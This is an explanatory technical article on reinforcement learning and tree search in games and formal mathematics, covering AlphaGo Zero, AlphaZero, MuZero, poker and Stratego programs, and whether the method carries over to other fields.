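# Reinforcement learning and test-time search in games and mathematics, and whether the method works in other fields

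## The basic method and two meanings of generalising

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action for each situation. The program tries actions, receives a number that measures how well the attempt went, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher. Test-time search is a separate technique in which an already trained program uses extra computation on a particular problem to explore possible continuations before it commits to an answer. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, combined the two in AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system from the same line of research, earned most of the points in a silver-medal-level score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

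Games and formal proofs, though, have unusually clear rules and outcomes for a system to learn from. People who cite these successes as a sign of what AI will do in other fields can mean two different things. They may mean that the same method would work if someone set it up again in a field such as chemistry, or that a system trained on mathematics would itself get better at chemistry.

### Learning from reward in a small game

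Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to illustrate every part of the method. A *state* is a position on the board, and an *action* is a legal move. The *reward* is the number a learning system receives as a measure of how well an attempt went. Here it is 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. The *policy* is the part of the system that assigns probabilities to possible next moves. On an empty board it might give the centre 0.5, each corner 0.1 and each edge square 0.025. The *value function* is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given position. With these rewards, it estimates the chance of winning.

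The reward in this game comes only at the end and doesn't show which moves mattered, whereas the value function assigns a number to every position along the way. When a task gives rewards at several steps, the goal is to maximise the expected sum Σ γᵗrₜ (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

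The simplest way to learn the values is to keep a table with one entry per position. Finished positions get their true result, 1 or 0, and everything else starts at 0.5. The program then plays a great many games. Mostly it picks the move that leads to the position with the highest entry, and now and then it picks at random, so that it keeps visiting positions it would otherwise never try. After each non-random move it adjusts one entry:

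V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the position that the program's last move produced, s′ is the position after its next move (or the final position, if the game ends first), and α is a small step size, say 0.1. The first time the program wins, the entry for the position one move before the win rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The next game that passes through that position raises the entry for the position before it from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, results affect the entries for earlier and earlier positions. If the opponent's way of playing is fixed and α shrinks suitably over time, the entries settle at the true chances of winning under best play.

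Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table, so the program uses a neural network instead. Adjusting the network after one position also changes its estimates for similar positions that the program has never seen. The program also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, it generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does. According to the survey by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, self-play can settle on strategies that are not the best available, and it needs a great deal of computing.

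### Why looking ahead beats the first guess

Suppose the program is playing crosses and holds the centre and the bottom-right corner. Its opponent holds the top-left corner and the top-middle square, and threatens to complete the top row. This position rarely came up in training, and the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to the middle-left square and only 0.1 to the top-right corner. A program that chooses its moves directly from this policy will usually lose.

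A program that looks ahead can use the rules to generate what follows. If crosses play anywhere except the top-right corner, noughts can complete the row at once. Playing in that corner threatens both the right-hand column and a diagonal, and noughts can block only one of them. By examining at most 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences of three moves, the program finds that a move it had neglected is a certain win. It finds this with the same policy and value function as before, because the rules let it replace its guesses with actual results.

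Most searches cannot reach the end of the game, but they still help. When the rules are exact and the value estimates are flawed, searching deeper usually gives better moves, though researchers know of exceptions. Search also helps because it uses all its computation on the current position, whereas a network's limited capacity has to cover every position that might arise.

Go has too many possible continuations for a program to check them all. A position offers about 250 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead means considering more than 15 million sequences, and a game lasts about 150 moves. Strong programs therefore use *tree search*, which explores possible continuations as a branching tree before choosing a move, and they use what they have learned to keep the tree small. The policy directs the search towards plausible moves, and the value function estimates the outcome from a position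 so that the search can stop before the game ends.

*Test-time compute* is computation spent on a particular problem after ordinary training has ended. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at the start of the 1990s, provided early evidence of its value. Tesauro and a colleague later had the program simulate many continuations from the current position before each move. The simulations took five to ten seconds per move and cut the program's error rate by a factor of four to six.

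### Language models, verifiers and Lean

A *language model* is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. That makes it a policy, with tokens in place of moves. Developers first train it to imitate text from the web, then usually to imitate demonstration answers written by people. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes an answer, the answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game with a single move, in which the prompt is the only state and the whole answer is the action. If the model can search the web or run code while working on its answer, the game has many moves and the model observes only part of the state.

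A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Each extra word takes computation, so a longer chain is a form of test-time compute, even if it never branches. A model can also use more compute by attempting a problem several times. Researchers call the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds *pass@k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.1, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A high pass@k is of little practical use unless there is a way to identify a successful attempt.

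A *verifier* is whatever determines whether an attempt succeeded: game rules, a proof checker, software tests, a simulator, another model acting as judge, or an experiment. During training, the verifier can also supply the reward. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, means training a language model on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

*Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. The user builds a proof by applying tactics, which are small programs that transform what remains to be proved. A core component called the kernel then checks the finished proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives proving the same structure as a game, in which the known hypotheses and remaining goals make up the state and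 each tactic is a move. Most mathematics exists only in ordinary prose, so the approach also depends on *autoformalisation*, the automatic translation of that prose into a formal language such as Lean. The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is a faithful translation of the intended question.

A series of related systems combined these pieces in different ways. TD-Gammon started from random weights, played 300,000 games against itself and matched the best backgammon programs of its day; later versions added search and played at about the level of the best humans. AlphaGo began by imitating human experts, improved through self-play, and used the resulting networks to guide a tree search. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that specialists had thought play at this level was at least ten years away. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi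 (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, without human games. AlphaProof applied the design to Lean and, for the hardest problems, added *test-time training*, which updates a model's weights on the particular problem it is trying to solve. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's R1 are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Their chain of thought largely replaces the tree search used in the game programs.

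### What a board game supplies for free

AlphaZero had less help than its predecessors, but it did have perfect knowledge of the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its search used the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The program could therefore simulate the game exactly, and the reward at the end was always correct.

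Practice was unlimited too. Every game of chess starts from the same position, and self-play produces as many different games as the computers have time for. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours, spending 40 milliseconds on each move. Each game took very little computation and losing one did no damage, but generating all of them took 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips.

Writers on language models have proposed similar conditions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), argues that what matters is how far an AI can practise a task, which requires an environment that is resettable, efficient and rewardable. Wei goes further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposing that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei's conditions are an objective standard of success, quick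 checking of many answers at once, little noise, and a reward that grades answers on a continuous scale.

"Proportional" is loose, since nobody has a unit of verifiability, and even the game programs fit the list imperfectly. Chess has no continuous reward, only wins, draws and losses, so the value function has to supply the gradations. Formal mathematics fits less well. Lean checks proofs about as well as anything can, but proving has no single starting position from which self-play can reach all the others. AlphaProof therefore needed a supply of problems as well as a good verifier, and Hubert and colleagues had to turn about one million ordinary-language problems into some 80 million formal ones to give it enough practice.

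| | Exact rules to simulate | Certain reward | Unlimited practice problems | Cheap attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Yes | Yes | Yes, through self-play | Yes |
| Formal mathematics | Yes; Lean executes each step | Yes, for the statement as written | No; someone must supply statements | Mostly; the hardest problems take days of computing |
| Programming | Mostly; code runs, but its users and surroundings are harder to reproduce | Partly; tests cover only some behaviour | Partly; tasks are plentiful, good tests less so | Mostly |
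| Laboratory science | Rarely; most simulators approximate | Partly; measurements are noisy | Partly; questions are plentiful, known answers are not | No; experiments use up time and materials |

The entries can change with effort. Wei observes that preparation makes checking easier, as an answer key does for a competition problem and a thorough set of tests does for a program. This is harder in laboratory science than in the other fields, because a new hypothesis may take a minute to state and years to test. More computing doesn't remove the wait unless a simulator can replace the experiment.

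### Method transfer and skill transfer

*Method transfer* means that the same training and search method works when researchers set it up from scratch in a new field. AlphaZero is the standard example. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for chess, shogi and Go. They changed little between games except the board encoding and the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the number of legal moves.

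The result, however, was three separate players, each of which started from random weights and learned only its own game. The chess network takes an 8 × 8 board as input, so it could not even accept a position from Go's 19 × 19 board. It also returns probabilities for 4,672 encoded moves, whereas Go has 362 possible moves.

Method transfer can also be partial. DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, learned 49 Atari video games with the same design and settings, and its developers reset its weights before it learned each game. It matched or beat human players on a large fraction of the games. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires planning far ahead, it did about as well as random button-pressing.

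*Skill transfer* means that a model trained in one field gets better in another field that its training left out. To test for it, researchers can measure a language model's score on programming tasks, train the model only on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and then measure the programming score again. If the score has gone up and the training included no programming, a skill has transferred. Language models make this test possible because they take in and produce text whatever the subject. In their survey of agentic reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues mention that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 drew wide attention for generalising across domains. But showing skill transfer requires a before-and-after comparison with the second field held out, because a model that scores highly in several fields may have trained on all of them.

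The method's success in a new field mainly shows that the field had a good enough verifier, enough problems, and attempts that took little enough time and compute for the loop to run. It doesn't show whether anything in the trained weights is useful elsewhere. AlphaZero's shogi player, for example, was trained separately from its chess player and would have been just as strong without it. Conversely, if training on mathematics made a model better at legal analysis, that would not be a reason to think reinforcement learning and search could work on legal cases directly, because nobody has a checker for legal arguments comparable to Lean.

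If only the method carries over, every new field needs its own verifier, problems and computing power, and the method stays largely unusable in fields without a decent verifier. If skills carry over too, training in fields where answers are easy to check improves performance in fields where checking is slow or impossible.

A more modest result is sometimes mistaken for generalising in one of these two senses. During training, AlphaProof solved a growing share of competition problems that Hubert and colleagues had kept out of its practice set. That rules out mere memorising, but the new problems were still mathematics, written in Lean and checked by the same verifier.

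## How search and learning improve each other in board games

DeepMind trained the networks in the first published version of AlphaGo without using search. One network, the policy, learned to predict human experts' moves from about 30 million positions, and self-play then adjusted it towards moves that won. A second, the value network, learned to predict the winner of games that the policy played against itself. DeepMind then combined both networks with a tree search, and the resulting program beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In the version that beat Lee Sedol the following March, the value network learned from fast games that the whole program, including its search, had played against itself.

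*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used search in training from the first game. The search chooses every move of self-play, and the network then learns to predict both the search's choices and the winner. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and trained without human games. AlphaZero is nearly the same algorithm without the features specific to Go.

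### What happens in one search

AlphaGo used separate neural networks for the policy and the value function. AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for both. For a position s, it returns the policy p, a probability for each possible move, and the value v, an estimate of the result for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

The search that uses them, *Monte Carlo tree search*, builds its tree one position at a time and concentrates on the moves that look most promising. The name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing it out to the end with quick, partly random moves. AlphaGo still combined these playouts with its value estimates, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero don't use playouts.

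For every move in the tree, the program stores the probability P that the network gave it, the number of times n that the search has tried it, and the average Q of the evaluations that followed. It then runs a fixed number of simulations, 1,600 per move when AlphaGo Zero was training and 800 for AlphaZero. Each simulation has four steps:

1. *Selection.* From the current position, the program follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
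2. *Expansion.* It adds that position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move.
3. *Evaluation.* The network processes the new position once. Its move probabilities become the P values of the new entries, and v serves as the estimate of the result. If the game is already over, the rules supply the true result.
4. *Backup.* The program goes back along the path it took. For each move on the path, it adds 1 to n and includes the new evaluation in the average Q. The evaluation changes sign at every step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

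In the selection step, the score of a move is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of visits to all the moves from that position together, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. Suppose that c = 1.5 and that a position has three legal moves, with N = 100:

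| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 60 | 1.5 × 0.2 × 10 / 61 = 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.5 × 0.5 × 10 / 21 = 0.36 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.3 | 20 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 10 / 21 = 0.21 | 0.31 |

The next simulation explores B, although A looks better so far. If it ends in a position worth 0.82 to the player choosing between these moves, B's average rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and its count to 21. If B's average instead stayed at 0.40, B would get the next 35 simulations before the search returned to A. A wrong guess by the network wastes some simulations, but the search can correct it with enough of them.

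When the simulations run out, the program converts the visit counts of the moves available in the current position into probabilities:

π(a) = n(a)^(1/τ) / Σ n(b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all legal moves. With the temperature τ at 1, visit counts of 60, 20 and 20 become probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game so that the games would differ, then played the most visited move.

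### How the search trains the network

Every position in a self-play game becomes a training example with two targets. One is π, the probabilities from the search. The other is z, the final result of the game for the player to move: +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with 0 for a draw in AlphaZero. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. In the example above, the network gave the three moves 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Had the search stopped there, its target would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the term would come to 1.35. A perfect match would bring it down to 0.95. The last term discourages large weights,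 and λ was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. (The original papers write c instead of λ, but it has nothing to do with the c in the selection rule.)

Training on this example would raise the network's probability for A and lower it for B. The next search from a similar position would then favour A from the start and could use more of its simulations to examine what happens after A.

The loop can also reinforce a mistake. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search may never try it, and the visit counts then train the network to keep that probability low. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. To guard against getting worse, it also required a new network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before generating training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with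 its latest weights.

### Why the loop improves itself

Search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone because it examines their consequences. When the network learns to imitate the search, it can come close in a single evaluation to what previously took 1,600 simulations. The next search uses this improved network and finds even better moves. The value estimates improve along with the policy because the network learns them from the results of games between stronger players. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the same process in terms of the stored games on which the network trains. Because search chooses the moves, new games are slightly better than the stored ones and gradually replace them.

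The original AlphaGo did not use search in its self-play training. The training made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely, so good moves in a lost game also became less likely. Search instead provides a separate training target for each position, and the target can favour a move the network would hardly ever have played.

At first the network's outputs are random, so the only reliable information comes from finished games. AlphaGo Zero's early play is consistent with this. After three hours of training it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours it showed an understanding of which groups of stones would survive and of influence over territory. It was late to understand ladders, which are long sequences of forced captures that human players learn early.

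Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) reached the same idea independently in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it *expert iteration*. The tree search, a slow "expert", finds good moves, and the neural network, a fast "apprentice", learns to imitate them. The network then guides the search, which makes the search stronger in the next round. The first version of their paper came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper was published.

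They tested the method on 9 × 9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A search that used a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search, which takes about as much time as running the network, gave a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without any search, also comfortably beat experts from earlier in training, which is direct evidence that the network was learning what the search had found.

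Anthony and colleagues also compared training the apprentice on the single move that the search chose with training it on the share of visits that each move received. Both apprentices predicted the expert's move about equally often, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. Visit shares carry more information because they distinguish positions with two nearly equal moves from those where every move but one loses. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, the most recent publicly available version of a program that had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Olympiad since 2009. A newer, unreleased version was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0, at least on a larger board.

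Why visit counts should make a good target was unclear at first, since DeepMind had designed the selection rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares approximate the policy y that maximises

Σ Q(a) y(a) − β · KL(P, y)

The first part is the average value of the moves that y would choose. KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, here the network's P and the new policy y. The weight β shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the best policy stays close to the network's probabilities after few simulations and depends mainly on the search results after many.

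For the three moves in the example, the best policy is about 0.46 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.09 for C. The rule selects B because it is the only move whose share of the visits, 20%, is below its share in the best policy. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the best policy intuitively as the one that gives every move the same score. In this example, each move would score about 0.56.

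When simulations are few compared with the number of legal moves, the visit counts only coarsely approximate the exact solution, and some moves get no visits at all. Grill and colleagues replaced the counts with the exact solution and got better results than the original algorithm in several domains, especially with small searches. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that small searches can yield many training positions but little new information, because they mostly repeat the network's initial preferences.

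### When the loop falls short

A round of search and training is not guaranteed to improve the policy. As *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out, search improves the policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough. If the network overrates a type of position, the search will steer towards it, and training on the visit counts will make the policy do the same. The results of finished games can correct the error, but only if self-play reaches such positions and the opponent, a copy of the same program, can exploit them.

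Researchers can check how much this matters in small games, where a perfect solver can grade every move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports such a test on Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar and try to avoid the poisoned corner. AlphaZero-type programs became strong at both games but did not routinely play perfectly. A program can therefore beat every available opponent and still misjudge positions that rarely arise in its own games. Researchers have also beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into unusual positions.

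A more basic objection is that search may not need to be part of training at all. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a network that predicts only values. To get the target for a position, their program looks one move ahead and takes the value of the best resulting position:

y(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) − γ V(s′)]

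R is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, and s′ the position after move a. The minus sign is there because V(s′) is the value for the opponent, who moves next. Training was stable, although methods of this sort have a reputation for instability because the network learns from its own estimates.

In Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex, the new values were more accurate than those of an AlphaZero program that Boige and colleagues trained on the same number of positions. Choosing moves by looking one step ahead was competitive with AlphaZero's full search and used much less computation. In preliminary tests on Othello and 9 × 9 Go, an existing AlphaZero-type program played better with the same number of simulations when its search used the new values.

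These results weaken the claim that tree search is necessary for learning good values, at least in games of this size. Searching deeper with the learned values still produced stronger play, so search remains useful for choosing moves. Nobody has yet shown that the simpler method can match AlphaZero on full-size Go, where a program must judge consequences much further ahead.

### Results in Go

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours, it overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. At the end of training, it beat that program 100–0 under the conditions of the original match. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

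A second version, with a larger network, trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. Silver and colleagues compared it with earlier versions in a tournament with five seconds per move, and they also entered its network alone, which simply played the move with the highest probability:

| Program | Searches during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
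| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 points to the program's Elo rating. By the Elo formula, a gap that large means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although Elo ratings are not reliable at such extremes. Even without search, the network was almost as strong as the program that had beaten Fan Hui, which ran a tree search on 176 graphics processors, so the network's weights now held much of what a search once had to work out during the game.

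The comparison measures only the benefit of searching during play. Even the network that played without search had learned from millions of searches during training, and the tournament included no network trained without them. How far extra training can replace search during play is a question for later experiments on scaling.

Training on human games worked less well than the loop. The researchers trained an identical network to predict human moves, and it matched professionals' choices in 54% of test positions, against 49% for the self-taught network after three days. Yet the self-taught player beat the one trained on human games within its first 24 hours. Predicting what people would play is a different goal from winning, and it limits what a program can learn to what people already do. Human data could still help produce a strong player. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo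 Zero but started from human games and had some handcrafted features. It lost to the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 11 games to 89, a much closer result than 0–100.

AlphaGo Zero's advantage over the earlier programs, including its 100–0 result, came from a better network as well as from self-play training. Using a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points in a test on a fixed set of games. Combining the policy and value functions in one network added roughly another 600, partly because both tasks then shaped the same representation of the board.

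### The same algorithm in chess and shogi

Chess looked less promising than Go. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board, which suits the type of image-recognition network that AlphaGo used. Chess suits it less well, because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in a single move. The best chess programs had also relied for decades on alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at each turn and skips branches that can't affect the result. Chess programs that used traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker.

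*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the final results for AlphaZero. AlphaZero played Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
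|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Stockfish | Elmo |
| Result for AlphaZero | Won 61% of games | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Won 91.2% of games |
| Training time | 13 days | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Layers in the board encoding | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Encoded moves | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |

AlphaZero won far more of the chess games than it lost, but because of the draws it scored about 57% of the available points, a lead of roughly 50 Elo. It had lost none of the 100 games in an earlier match, played at one minute per move. In the longer match, AlphaZero ran on four AI chips and Stockfish on 44 processor cores, so the score does not compare the algorithms on equal computing power. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong library of openings.

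In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network let it ignore most continuations. In the 2017 version of the paper, Silver and colleagues suggested another reason why Monte Carlo tree search worked. A neural network occasionally makes large errors when it evaluates positions. Alpha-beta search can carry the largest of these errors up to its evaluation of the current position, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, which tends to cancel the errors out. They did not test this explanation separately.

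AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network design and settings in all three games, except for the exploration noise and the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps. AlphaGo Zero had gained eight training examples from every position, because a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. Chess and shogi lack this symmetry, so Silver and colleagues did not use it in AlphaZero, even for Go, and the program still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

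AlphaZero trained a new network from scratch for each game. Most of the computing went into self-play, with 5,000 chips generating games and only 16 newer ones training the network. The developers also had to write a board encoding, a list of moves and an exact set of rules for each game, though a successor, MuZero, later learned its own model for planning.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the final results, that the algorithm could potentially master any game of perfect information (one in which nothing is hidden from the players). They also acknowledged that very highly skilled AI systems often fail when their task changes even slightly.

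## Games with hidden information, unknown rules or unusual opponents

The AlphaZero method worked for Go, chess and shogi with few changes, but these games have a lot in common. Their rules fit into a short program, both players see the whole board, and self-play covers most of the positions a strong opponent is likely to reach. Games without these features are a harder test of whether the method transfers. Learning from reward has worked in many of them, but search has needed more changes, and some very strong programs don't use it.

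### Learning a model when the rules are unknown

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, has to predict which position follows each move instead of working it out from the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three learned functions:

- *Representation* converts what the program observes, such as a Go board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
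- *Dynamics* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the expected reward.
- *Prediction* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

The tree search works much as it does in AlphaZero, except that it steps from one hidden state to the next. To train the functions, MuZero takes a position from a stored game, applies the next five actions from that game and compares its predictions with the record:

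l = Σ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to k = 5 steps ahead. The model predicts the reward r, the value v and the policy p. Their respective targets are the observed reward u, the later outcome z and the search's move probabilities π. Each ℓ measures the gap between a prediction and its target. The last term, as in AlphaGo Zero, discourages large weights. No term requires the hidden state to describe the board, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect its predictions.

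MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its Go model still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program, which did not plan ahead. Search helped much less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate, and the policy played well even without looking ahead.

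MuZero learns without being given the rules, but it still has to practise on the actual game. It trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version that repeatedly re-analysed old games with its newest network used only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median human-normalised score of 731%. Few tasks outside computer games allow even that much trial and error.

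### Why a poker position has no single value

Concealed cards in poker cause a different problem, which MuZero was not designed to handle. The value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one whenever either player chooses scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, all three choices are worth 0 on average, so a search that looks one move ahead cannot determine the right proportions. But if the player always chooses rock, an opponent who notices will always choose paper, and the value of rock falls from 0 to −1.

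Programs for such games therefore aim for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the best possible result against a worst-case opponent. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces an opponent who plays the best reply to it.

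The best strategy can also depend on parts of the game that can no longer be reached. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives the example of a coin toss that only the first player sees. That player can either sell the coin, for a gain of 50 cents if it landed heads or a loss of 50 cents if it landed tails, or let the second player guess how it landed. The first player loses $1 if the guess is correct and wins $1 if it is wrong. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%, which makes selling and playing equally good for the first player whichever way the coin landed. If the two selling prices are swapped, the second player should instead guess heads 75% of the time and tails 25%, although the guessing game is unchanged. A search that covers only what can still happen from the current position would miss this.

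Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, started from a strategy for the whole game. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how it computed this "blueprint" for a simplified version with fewer bet sizes. It used *counterfactual regret minimisation*, an algorithm that plays through the game repeatedly, records how much better each alternative would have done, and shifts probability towards those that would have improved the result most. The average of its strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

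Libratus looked up its early moves in the blueprint because its search always ran to the end of the hand and was too slow for the first half of the game, as *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains. In the last two of the four betting rounds, it solved the rest of the hand in finer detail, and solved it again when the opponent made an unexpected bet. Such a search can keep the new strategy safe by giving the imagined opponent the extra option of refusing to enter this part of the game and collecting what they could have won against the blueprint. The solution then has to be at least as hard to exploit as the blueprint.

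ReBeL, built by Brown and colleagues at Facebook, came closer to AlphaZero's loop. Their paper illustrates the idea with a simple card game in which a referee holds the players' cards. Each player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 possible cards, and the referee then picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually has. Everyone can update the probability that each player holds each card, so nothing relevant is private. The "position" is now the public history plus 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and this kind of position does have a single value under best play.

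ReBeL learns these values through self-play. It solves the next few moves with regret minimisation, uses its value network to estimate the value of positions where the search stops, and trains the network on the result. In a game without hidden information, this method is similar to AlphaZero. Because a real opponent's strategy is unknown, ReBeL assumes the strategy from a randomly chosen iteration of its solver. Brown and colleagues proved that this approximates equilibrium play on average if the value network is accurate.

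ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. Kim had done best of the four professionals who played Libratus. Libratus had beaten the four together by 147, so the figures don't show which program is stronger. *Student of Games* (2021) extended the idea to one algorithm that played chess, Go, poker and the pursuit game Scotland Yard, which is good evidence that the method transfers. But the list of probabilities grows with the number of possibilities for a player's hidden information, which is 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em.

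### Stratego without search, and then with it

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for ReBeL's list. DeepNash, the program Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, does not use search. It chooses moves from its policy, with some filtering of unlikely moves and obvious mistakes.

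Simple self-play can go round in circles in such games, because each new strategy beats the last one and then loses to the next. DeepNash avoids this by changing the reward:

r′ = r − η log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + η log[ρ(b) / ρ_ref(b)]

Here π and ρ are the policies of the player and the opponent, a and b are their actions, and "ref" marks a fixed reference policy for each. A penalty, scaled by η, lowers a player's reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does. In simple games, the penalty makes learning settle on one pair of policies. These become the new references, and repeating the process provably leads to an equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash approximates this procedure with a neural network.

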